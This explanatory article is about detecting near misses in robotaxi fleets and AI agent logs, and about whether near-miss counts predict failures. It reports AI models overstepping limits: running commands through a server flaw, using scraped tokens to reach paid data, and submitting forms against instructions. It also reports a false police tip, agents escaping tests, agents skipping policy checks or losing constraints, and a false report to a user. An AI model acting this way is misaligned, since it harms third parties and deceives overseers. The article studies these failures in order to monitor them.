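The table's excellent results for agreement rely on the optimistic assumption that the detectors are independent. They share sensors, so fog could trigger both. Requiring agreement also discards every near miss that looks normal, including the tailgating and probably the school buses, and every anomaly that points to an undefined harm. Requiring it makes sense for deciding when to wake an engineer at night, but not for deciding which events get reviewed at all.

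For routine review, a team can keep one list of events ranked by near-miss grade and another ranked by anomaly score, and give each a fixed share of its time. This keeps harmless oddities, such as carnival floats, from crowding out familiar dangers, such as tailgating. A third, smaller share should go to randomly chosen episodes that neither detector flagged. If reviewers find nothing dangerous in 300 of those, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged episodes are dangerous. That sample is much too small to test for rare precursors, but it would reveal a common dangerous behavior that both detectors had missed.

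Each list should also inform the other. Suppose an anomaly detector flags strange reflections on a road, which turn out to be floodwater. The team decides that driving into deep water is a failure, adds it to the specification, and searches old logs for cars that came close to doing so. The near-miss detector now covers floodwater, so the anomaly detector can learn to treat it as normal.

Anomaly detection works well on near-miss counts. If a fleet normally passes a stopped school bus once a week and the events are independent, the chance of five or more in a week is about 0.4 percent. That count would be anomalous even if each pass looked unremarkable. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise of this kind in the event rate.

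Someone still has to act on the warning. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the district says that the company knew about the violations because it paid every ticket on time, and that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when its cars are proven to keep breaking a traffic law. A team can set a limit before the events begin, such as suspending driving near school buses after three confirmed passes in a month. At the average rate of the 12 citations in the recall filing, a fleet would reach that limit in about two weeks.

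## Finding near misses in the action logs of software agents

A robotaxi's log records a near miss as a distance or a hard stop, but the log of an agent that handles airline bookings contains a conversation and a list of commands, with nothing to measure in metres or seconds. The agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that look up or change data such as the details of a reservation. It has a near miss when it skips a check that the rules require, or loses track of a constraint that should have limited its actions, but nothing goes wrong.

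This log is better than a car's in that it can contain every source of information the model has about a particular booking: its instructions, the conversation and the results of its tool calls. Software can therefore check whether the agent had the facts it needed before it acted.

### A cancellation without a look at the booking date

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline refunds a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking or if the customer bought travel insurance. The customer gives the reservation number and says they booked this morning. The agent cancels the reservation without checking when it was booked.

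If the customer told the truth, the database ends up the same as if the agent had checked the booking date. Tests of such agents usually compare the final database with the correct one, so this run passes. If the customer had booked last week, the same command would have broken the policy. Like the pedestrian's jump, the customer's honesty prevented a failure but was not a designed safeguard.

Rabinovich and colleagues search for such cases using ToolGuard, an earlier system from the same research group at IBM. ToolGuard uses a language model to turn a written policy into guard code, short programs that check whether a proposed change is allowed. The guard for cancellations looks up the reservation, compares its booking time with the current time, and approves the cancellation if less than 24 hours have passed. ToolGuard normally runs this code before the agent's command takes effect, but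 here they run it afterwards, on the log.

Their program first finds each call that changed data, here the cancellation, and notes its arguments, here the reservation number. It then replays the guard code with the same arguments. Whenever the guard asks for information, such as the reservation's details, the program searches the earlier part of the log for a call that obtained it. Any call that returned the same facts will do, so an agent that had listed all of the customer's reservations with their dates would pass. The customer's own statement does not count. If no suitable call exists, the program reports a near miss:

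near miss(c) = true if, for at least one item the guard needs, no call that could supply it comes before c

Here c is the call that changed data. One missing item is enough, even if the agent looked up everything else.

The test is pass-or-fail and checks only whether the agent obtained the information. An agent that opened the reservation and ignored the date would count as properly informed. An agent that skipped the lookup gets the same result whether the customer had a strong reason to lie or none. In another example from the paper, a patient booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price, and almost every agent accepts this without checking. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 customers who say they booked today is wrong, and one in ten who claim Gold membership is. Skipping the membership check would then be a near miss with five times the remaining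 failure probability of skipping the date check. Deciding how large a change to allow in a replay therefore means deciding how unreliable a customer to imagine.

### How accurate the search is

The hardest step is recognising that two different lookups supply the same fact. Rabinovich and colleagues tried having a language model read and search each log directly, and having it write a single program to search every log. To check the results, one of the researchers labelled by hand about 200 runs from each of two agents, and found near misses in 7 percent of each agent's runs.

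Precision is the share of reported near misses that were real, and recall is the share of real ones that the search found. In each cell, the first figure is for runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and the second is for runs by Kimi K2.5.

| Search method | Model used for the search | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance | GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41, 0.35 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Program written in advance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
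| Model reads each log | GPT-5.1-Codex | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 1.00 |
| Model reads each log | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.78, 1.00 |

The program written by GPT-5.1-Codex often failed to find lookups that the agent had made. A team that relied on it would have reported near-miss rates of 17 and 20 percent instead of 7, and might have blamed the agents. The perfect scores in the second row are based on about 14 near misses per agent, judged by one person. Rabinovich and colleagues chose the program in that row because it did best on these runs, then used it on four more agents without a similar check.

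Errors in the guard code also cause errors in the search results. If ToolGuard leaves out a rule, the search will never report that an agent skipped the check for that rule.

### Six models and 50 airline tasks

The main experiment used a corrected version of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times, with another language model playing the customer. Only runs in which the agent changed data can contain a near miss, so the near-miss rates below are shares of those runs. The violation rates are shares of all runs.

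| Agent | Runs that changed data | Near misses | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

Qwen's rate is low partly because it changed data far more often than the others, which made its denominator larger. It sometimes changed data when the task did not call for it, and it failed the most tasks.

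Agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was available before they moved a customer to it. Several also charged or refunded the payment method on the original reservation without checking that it was still on the customer's account. Both assumptions are easy to make and usually correct, which is why the runs ended well.

Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relation between the violation rate and the near-miss rate. The two rates in the table have a correlation of about −0.57, but this becomes about +0.25 when GPT-5 chat is excluded. Six models are too few to determine whether the rates are related.

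There is also a reason to expect a confusing result. Suppose an agent makes u changes without the required check, and the policy happens to forbid a share q of them:

violations = u · q

near misses = u · (1 − q)

If an agent skips the check in 30 cancellations and 10 of those customers were not entitled to cancel, there are 10 violations and 20 near misses. If 20 of the 30 customers were not entitled the next month, there are 20 violations and 10 near misses, even though the agent's behaviour has not changed. A team that wants to monitor this behaviour should therefore count every skipped check, whether or not it led to a violation.

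### Whether skipped checks go with wrong actions

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put small fixed programs called gates between the agent and an airline's database. One gate blocked any change to a record that the agent had not read during the session. Of the 90 changes it blocked, 70 were not part of the correct solution.

So 78 percent of the changes to unread records were wrong. This is limited evidence that a skipped check warns of failure, because the paper doesn't give the share of wrong changes among records the agent had read. Its main agent, the small model GPT-4o mini, failed about 70 percent of the tasks when run without gates, so wrong changes may have been common whether or not it had read the record. A blocked agent can also try again, so several blocks may come from one run. Removing this gate from a set of five slightly raised the success rate.

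One task closely resembles the earlier cancellation, except that the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Skipping the check was harmless with the honest customer, but here it meant that agents without the gates succeeded in at most 1 of 16 attempts. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16, because the gate for cancellations reads the reservation itself.

### Guards can raise the near-miss count

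Newer models skip checks as well. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts individual changes to data instead of whole runs. It reports that on airline tasks, GPT-5.4 made 33.8 percent of its changes without a required lookup, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 14.7 percent of its changes without one.

With ToolGuard's code added to block forbidden changes, these figures rose to 38.5 and 35.5 percent. Yet both agents more reliably refused requests that the policy forbids, and Sonnet refused correctly in all four trials of every such task. Kang and colleagues suspect that a blocked agent changes the details of its command until the guard accepts it, without doing the missing lookup.

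That habit may matter less than it appears from the count, because the guard made 7 to 10 lookups of its own per run, which are not among the agent's calls. If the guard has read the booking date, the agent's failure to read it is much less dangerous. Counting only the agent's calls measures how careful the agent is, so a team that wants to know how close the whole system came to failure has to include the guard's lookups.

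### The zeros in telecom

In August 2026 the same three researchers published a larger audit. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, compared an unguarded GPT-5.4 agent with two systems in which another model supervises it. PolicyGuard reviews each change before it happens. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a flow chart and follows the agent through it from the start of the conversation. The table gives the share of changes that lacked a required lookup, among runs that ended correctly:

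| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% | 0% |
| PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% | 0% |

The agents' conduct in the telecom column is apparently perfect because the test detects only their lookups in the company's systems, and they made all of those. Much of the telecom work happens on the customer's own phone. The agent has to ask whether the customer is travelling, confirm a price, or talk them through a series of settings in the right order, and the test doesn't detect whether it did.

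A second audit of the telecom runs found policy violations that this had missed. Two of the researchers separately listed the steps the policy required, in order, then agreed on a common list. Without supervision, 79 of 160 runs ended correctly, but only 28 of those followed every step in order. The other 51 skipped a step or did one out of order, even though the measured near-miss rate for telecom was zero. With PolicyGuide, 142 runs ended correctly, and 90 of them followed every step.

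In the airline column, near misses appear to be more common with PolicyGuard, but the paper that introduced PolicyGuard reported a fall from 33.8 to 29.1 percent for the same agent. The most likely explanation is that the audits counted slightly different sets of calls. If so, whether PolicyGuard seemed to help depended on which calls were counted, a choice that most readers would skip over.

### Constraints that disappear when agents delegate

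An agent can also hand work to other agents, and a restriction may be lost in the handover. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 600 office tasks in which the agents have to do some preparation but leave the final action to the user. In one task, they have to check a company's pending payments and draft a batch for approval, but must not issue any payment. The agents have tools for both drafting and paying, and nobody tries to trick them.

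A constraint counts as lost if it is weaker or missing by the time it reaches an agent that acts. The paper defines a near miss as a run with a lost constraint but no unauthorised action. A language model labelled whether each constraint had survived. Its labels matched human labels in 91 percent of a test sample, but it missed about one loss in six.

Xu and colleagues compared five models in eight arrangements, some with a lead agent directing others and some with agents working as equals. Across these 40 combinations, constraint loss and unauthorised actions had a correlation of −0.26, so groups that lost the constraint more often were, if anything, slightly less likely to take unauthorised actions.

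One model accounts for the minus sign. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the constraint in about 45 percent of its runs and took unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 percent. Without its eight combinations, the published rates give a correlation of about +0.38. The most informative comparison is between teams with a lead agent, including a mixed team in which Sol led and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work:

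| Team | Runs with a lost constraint | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol leading, Nano working | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |

The first two teams lost the constraint about equally often. In the first, Sol's restraint was the last barrier and nearly always prevented a violation, but that barrier was much weaker in the second. A company that looked only at violations in the all-Sol team would have concluded that the system was safe, then swapped in cheaper workers. Looking at near misses as well would have revealed the risk of that change.

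In the third team's results, at most 1.7 of the 9.4 percentage points can have involved a lost constraint. In the remaining runs, as far as the judge could tell, the agents received the restriction and overstepped anyway, a failure that this kind of near miss can't reveal.

Near misses in agent logs are a poor basis for ranking systems by how often they fail today, because two systems with the same near-miss rate can have very different barriers against failure. Near misses are more useful for finding out what a system depends on, such as honest customers or a cautious model, and for asking what would happen if that changed. For this purpose, the log entry should record which barrier held, as it should for a robotaxi.

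The final message to the user can be false, so it cannot replace the log. In one MasDrift run, a mixed team had to prepare a child's immunisation record for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The agents sent the record twice, then told the user that they had sent nothing.

### Claude on live websites

All of these experiments used simulated customers and invented records. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes the company's view that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Most of them were failures that did little damage, although that description makes them sound like near misses.

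Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the individual cases. Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands there and finish its calculation. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's map page and queried the map's server directly, reaching data that the public normally has to pay for. Any reasonable specification would prohibit running commands on someone else's server, so the first case was a failure rather than a near miss as soon as the commands ran, even though no damage followed.

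Testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in web forms and stop before the final submission. It submitted several of them because it expected another confirmation page. On a website with such a page, the same click would have submitted nothing, and the model would have appeared in the log to stop in time. Any such runs are the true near misses. A team could find them by searching the logs for every click on a submit button that led to a confirmation page, whether or not the model then stopped.

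On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center.

Whether this was a near miss depends on how the failure was defined. Haiku did send invented evidence to the police, but the spam filter stopped it one step before detectives could spend time on it. The filter is a designed barrier, but Anthropic neither built nor controlled it. Haiku did not violate the letter of its instructions, which ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The method of Rabinovich and colleagues would also have found nothing, because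 without a rule there is no guard code to replay.

### Who noticed, and when

Anthropic found these events by reading old logs. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the review began after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic dates the start to 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, once the logs showed that Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest of those incidents happened in April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

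The review started with cybersecurity tests in which the models were supposed to have no internet access. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic later widened it to tests that use live websites, internal use and training. This helps to explain why Anthropic did not find the tip to the police until 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it. Anthropic told the police on 8 October, and the department called the delay unacceptable. The department's spam filter had caught the tip at once, but did not identify the sender as an AI system.

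The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an earlier round of such a search, which found four incidents on the open internet. At that scale, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would have produced about 480 false alarms alongside those four incidents.

The same kind of search can find real near misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that automated monitors found several faults in the setup of the company's sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models. Models had used these faults, but none had compromised an outside system. Anthropic has also built a classifier that alerts a person and blocks an escape attempt before the command runs. Each blocked attempt is a near miss stopped by a designed barrier, and it reaches a reviewer within minutes instead of months if somebody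 reads the alerts.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

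The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that caught such a model before it did any damage would have to report a near miss. Skipped checks, lost constraints and the false police tip fall well short of this definition.

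New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the wording close to California's, so the new law will also leave out nearly all near misses.

Ghaffary writes that on the day of Anthropic's report, Trump administration officials said they now require AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. The requirement would cover the university and the Philadelphia police but not the airline's cancellation, because an honest customer got the refund the policy allowed and there is no affected party to notify.

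## Testing whether near-miss counts predict failures

Near-miss counts can predict failures only if near misses and failures share causes and occur in a stable proportion. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has had 300 near misses for every collision. If that proportion holds, a year with 600 near misses should have about two collisions, and engineers who halve the near misses will also halve the collisions. But if collisions come mostly from faults that rarely cause near misses, the count can fall while the risk of a collision rises.

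Saying that near misses predict failures may mean that they show which places are dangerous, that they can be used to estimate a system's failure rate, or that they reveal new failure modes. Each claim needs different evidence. A city choosing which junction to rebuild only needs to know where the danger is greatest. A regulator deciding whether to license a fleet needs a rate, such as collisions per million miles. An engineer looking for an unknown software fault needs neither a ranking of places nor a rate, because a single near miss may expose the fault.

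### Heinrich's ratio

In his 1931 book on industrial accidents, the source of the shared-cause assumption, H. W. Heinrich also estimated that if the same kind of accident happens to the same person 330 times, 300 will cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a disabling injury. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, explains that Heinrich based this estimate on insurance claims. Safety managers usually draw the ratio 300:29:1 as a triangle.

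Other researchers found different ratios. In 1976 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For every serious injury, he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 incidents with property damage and 600 with no visible damage. A study of West German records found 70,000 near accidents for every death. These figures don't strictly contradict one another, since deaths are rarer than serious injuries, but no single ratio fits all purposes. Wright points out that railway maintenance workers tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, with little in between.

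Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are lost. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) also cites a critic, Fred Manuele, who argues that fatal accidents often happen without any earlier warning from minor ones. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, written with two co-authors, departed from his earlier view and concluded that severe and minor injuries have different causes. It noted that electricity accounted for 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary injuries.

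Wright objects that this confuses how often each severity occurs with what causes it. An electric shock is more likely to kill than a dropped box, but fatal and harmless shocks may still have the same causes. A fair test therefore has to compare the causes of harmless and severe events.

### Comparing causes on the railways

Wright studied 240 incidents at one British railway company. Some had killed or injured people, some had only caused damage, and the rest were near misses. The reports came from management investigations and from a confidential, voluntary reporting scheme for staff. Wright assigned 750 causes to the incidents, about three each, using a list of 21 factors, and compared how often each factor appeared at each level of severity.

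Eighteen of the 21 factors showed no significant difference between near misses and accidents. The exceptions were training, procedures and knowledge-based errors, which are mistakes people make when reasoning through an unfamiliar situation. With 21 tests at the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about one exception. Wright called the result "qualified support" for the idea that near misses and accidents share causes. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) describes a similar comparison at one British company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in near misses and accidents in which trains on Dutch railways had passed a red signal.

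The causes may differ even if the test finds no significant difference. If the 240 incidents are split evenly into three groups, a test like this will more often than not miss the difference when a factor is present in 10 percent of near misses and 20 percent of accidents. The factors are also broad. In a robotaxi's log, "perception error" could cover both failing to detect a child behind a van and failing to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, and fixing one problem would not fix the other.

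Even identical causes don't guarantee a stable proportion. If a barrier fails with probability p each time a dangerous event tests it, then:

near misses per failure = (1 − p) / p

A brake that fails in 5 percent of dangerous events gives 19 near misses per collision. If engineers reduce the failure rate to 1 percent, the ratio rises to 99. The causes of the dangerous events are the same, and there are slightly more near misses, but collisions have fallen by four fifths. Each update to a robotaxi's software can shift its ratio of near misses to collisions in the same way.

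### Dangerous mines and dangerous roads

Yorio and Moore asked whether a mine with more minor incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. They used US government records of 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012, which included 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year. They counted an event as a near miss if the mine had to report it even though it injured nobody, such as a roof fall, a fire or a hoist failure.

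In Yorio and Moore's study of mines, each additional near miss multiplied the odds of a death in the following year by 1.08. The figure fell to 1.02 when they controlled for hours worked and injuries at the mine. Large, busy mines have more near misses and more deaths, which explains much of the original effect. In the controlled model, working 2.7 times as many hours raised the odds of a death as much as 39 extra near misses did.

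The remaining effect is statistically significant but small. Judging by how long the mines stayed open, about one mine in 300 had a death in any given year. Ten extra near misses would raise that to about one in 250. An inspector with time to visit a tenth of the mines could reasonably use such a figure to help choose them, but not to predict which mine will have a death.

The mines also provide a test of whether the proportion is stable. In *Heinrich Revisited*, a follow-up to the study, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) calculate that about 83 near misses raise the risk of a death as much as one permanently disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the uncontrolled ratios of 1.08 for a near miss and 6.63 for a disabling injury imply about 25 near misses, and the controlled ratios of 1.02 and 1.37 imply about 16. Minor injuries, which should come between near misses and disabling injuries,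 had no significant effect in the controlled model.

Roads offer far more data. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from the wheel speeds of cars whose drivers were navigating with Google's Android Auto. Within a month, 18 times as many segments had a hard brake as had a reported crash, so a safety team would not have to wait years for a usable count.

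Li and colleagues modelled each segment's crashes per vehicle-mile from the logarithm of its hard brakes per mile, controlling for road type, lanes, ramps and bends. The coefficient on braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a segment with twice the braking rate has 2^0.23 = 1.17 times the crash rate in Virginia and 2^0.02 = 1.01 times in California. Both results are statistically significant, but this means little for California, because with 100,000 segments even a negligible effect can be significant.

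The case study is a merge between two freeways in the San Francisco Bay area. The merge had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its braking rate was more than 70 times the average for Californian freeways. By the Californian coefficient, a braking rate 70 times as high is associated with only 9 percent more crashes. The presence of a ramp is associated with about 3.5 times as many crashes. A team would therefore have learned more about crash risk at this merge from a map of ramps than from the braking rate.

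Li and colleagues compared crashes from previous years with hard braking from a recent month, and found that roads with many past crashes have more hard braking now. They acknowledge that this timing limits the result to stable causes, such as road layout and local driving habits. The result doesn't show whether braking rises before crashes do, which a fleet operator watching a monthly chart needs to know.

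Near misses mark dangerous places, and this is the best supported of the three claims. The strength of the relationship can vary more than tenfold between two American states, so a team should check it in the area where they plan to use near-miss counts.

### Extending the tail to a collision

A failure rate is harder to obtain. A fleet would have to drive about three million miles without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it crashes less than once per million miles. Traffic researchers use extreme value theory to estimate collision rates from near misses, without any crash records. This branch of statistics is used to estimate the probability of events more extreme than any in the data, such as a flood higher than a river has ever reached.

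*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The analyst first takes the shortest time to collision in each encounter and reverses its sign, so that larger values are more dangerous and a collision is at 0.

Analysts next choose a threshold and keep only the events beyond it. A loose threshold includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different pattern from near misses, while a strict one leaves too few events. Analysts plot the average amount by which events exceed each possible threshold, and look for the point where the plot becomes straight and the fitted parameters stop changing. Liu and colleagues, for example, chose a threshold of 1.1 seconds.

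The analyst then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which events go beyond the threshold. Theory shows that excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this distribution for a wide range of data. The probability that an event goes more than y beyond the threshold is:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, sets how far events typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape, ξ, sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at y = σ/|ξ|.

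Finally, the analyst extends the fitted curve to the point of collision. If the threshold is 1.5 seconds, a collision is an excess of 1.5. With N events a year beyond the threshold:

expected collisions a year = N × (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose a fleet has 2,000 events a year below 1.5 seconds and the fitted scale is 0.4. With a shape of −0.2, the formula gives 2,000 × 0.25⁵, or about 2 collisions a year. With a shape of −0.1, it gives 2,000 × 0.625¹⁰, or about 18. The two curves differ much less where there are plenty of data:

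| Time to collision below | Events a year, shape −0.2 | Events a year, shape −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.0 s | 475 | 526 |
| 0.5 s | 63 | 113 |
| 0 s (collision) | 2 | 18 |

The predictions differ by about 10 percent at one second and by a factor of nine at the point of collision. With a shape parameter below about −0.27, the tail would end before it reached a collision, so the analyst would predict that collisions never happen.

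If the events were independent, the standard error of the shape would be about 0.02 with all 2,000 events and about 0.08 with 100. The two shapes differ by only 0.1, so an analyst could tell them apart with 2,000 events but not reliably with 100. An analyst with so few events should report a range of collision rates instead of a single figure.

The method also treats a collision as a more extreme version of a near miss, and more data don't remove this difficulty. A fleet's near misses may come mostly from cars that brake slightly late, while its collisions come mostly from cars that never detect the pedestrian and don't brake. The late braking would then determine the fitted shape, and the estimate would describe a kind of collision that the fleet rarely has.

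### Predictions compared with real crashes

Liu and colleagues tested the method at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England, where police had recorded 17 crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. They used simulated near misses, which would let planners assess a junction before it is built. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times with a standard rule-based model of drivers, and again with a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic.

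The rule-based model, with its default settings, produced no usable predictions at any of the five junctions. The machine-learning model's predictions fell within the 95 percent confidence interval for the real crash rate at all five. At the worst junction, it predicted 4.25 crashes a year, and the actual rate was 2.67.

The score of five out of five is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervals are very wide. A junction with one crash a year has an interval from 0.21 to 2.92. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five, though choosing that number takes hindsight.

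The predictions were also unstable. For the main result, Liu and colleagues fitted the distribution to each of the five simulated hours separately and averaged the predictions. When they fitted it once to all five hours combined, the prediction for one junction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, against an actual rate of 1, and only three of the five junctions were still within their intervals. At another junction, the fitted shape ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 between repeats of the same hour. In the example above, with the scale held at 0.4, shapes in that range would give predictions from zero to about 34 collisions a year.

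Counting the simulated crashes directly gave even worse estimates, ranging from none at some junctions to 47,304 a year at the junction with the most. Training data contain many near misses but hardly any crashes, so the model had apparently learned how drivers get into danger and escape it, but not how they fail to escape. The same could be true of any simulator that a team uses to grade or replay near misses.

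Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, also applied this kind of model to recordings from autonomous vehicles at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They projected each vehicle forward as a rectangle and looked for near misses with other vehicles and with kerbs and medians, which most earlier work had left out. They kept the most dangerous moment in each short stretch of recording, rather than every moment beyond a threshold, and let the risk vary with speed, distance and road layout.

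Anis and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.89 for encounters between vehicles on the stretches between junctions, and 0.75 for encounters with kerbs and medians at junctions. But they define "crash occurrence risk" as the probability that the time to collision falls below a set critical value. A model can predict very short times to collision well without predicting crashes well, so these scores don't establish a failure rate.

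In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) review several ways to reduce the road testing that automated vehicles need, and consider one of them, extreme value analysis, very promising. Åsljung and colleagues had earlier applied it to ordinary driving data and obtained collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics, using far less driving than a conventional test needs. They also found that the estimates depend heavily on the choice of proximity measure. Betschinske and colleagues found no published criteria for making that choice, and Salah and colleagues conclude that no single measure is valid everywhere. Betschinske and colleagues do not think any of the alternatives they reviewed can fully replace road testing.

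For now, failure rates estimated from near misses are rough and may be wrong by a factor of ten. They can help a team compare two designs under the same assumptions, but a regulator shouldn't license a fleet based on them.

### Whether near misses reveal new failure modes

A correlation or a fitted tail can't show whether near misses reveal new failure modes, because both methods start from counts and leave out what happened in each event. Near misses in the mines helped to predict which mines would have a death, even though the near misses and the deaths often had different causes. Moore and colleagues report that roof falls made up 73 percent of the near misses but only 9 percent of the deaths, while powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused 0.4 percent of the near misses and 29 percent of the deaths. Near misses probably helped with prediction because a badly run mine neglects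 both its roof and its vehicles. A manager who fixed only the hazards behind most near misses would have made the roof safer without addressing powered haulage, the largest cause of death.

The evidence for this claim comes from individual cases. Pilots' reports revealed the wake turbulence behind the Boeing 757 before it caused accidents. Naziri and Stocco found the Apollo driving system's growing swerves by changing harmless simulated events. These cases show that near misses can reveal a failure mode, but not how often they do.

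A fleet operator could measure how much near misses add to an ordinary hazard analysis in predicting collisions. At the end of a year, its reviewers would list every failure mode they had found in near misses, in enough detail that not every crash would match. A separate team would list failure modes from the hazard analysis. A year later, both teams would compare their lists with the collisions that had happened since. If the near-miss list matched eight of ten collisions but the hazard analysis had predicted seven of those eight, near misses would have added one correct prediction.

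### Airlines that learned from near misses, and some that did not

People's reactions to near misses can also affect what happens later. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), using data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger.

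The finding matches the laboratory results on "vulnerable" and "resilient" near misses, but here the outcome was accidents rather than questionnaire answers. It also complicates every test of whether more failures follow more near misses. If an airline investigates a frightening near miss and fixes the cause, fewer accidents follow. A good safety programme therefore weakens the correlation between near misses and accidents that people would cite to justify it. A weak correlation can mean either that near misses are uninformative or that someone acted on them.

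### How a count goes wrong

A near-miss count means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. If a fleet's near misses rise from 200 to 300 while its mileage doubles, the rate per mile has fallen by a quarter. The measure also has to account for driving conditions. Liu and colleagues matched their simulations to traffic between 8 and 9 on weekday mornings, then scaled the results up to all 8,760 hours in a year, which treats every hour as rush hour. A robotaxi fleet's near misses per mile could double when it moves from suburban afternoons to city nights, even if its software stays the same.

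Under-reporting can make near misses seem rarer than injuries, the reverse of Heinrich's triangle. By his ratio, the mines should have had about ten near misses for every minor injury, but their records contain 22,140 near misses and about 147,000 injuries that led to lost or restricted days or to medical treatment. The main reason is presumably that mines are required to report only some kinds of events without injuries. These include roof falls and hoist failures but not a truck narrowly missing a miner, which also helps explain why so few of the recorded near misses involve haulage.

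A team with two separate sources can estimate how many near misses went unrecorded. Suppose a fleet's software logs 80 near misses in a month and passengers report 30, with 12 events in both sets. The software logged 12 of the passengers' 30, or 40 percent. If it logged the same share of all near misses, there were about 80/0.4 = 200. The true number is probably higher, since dramatic events are more likely to appear in both sets.

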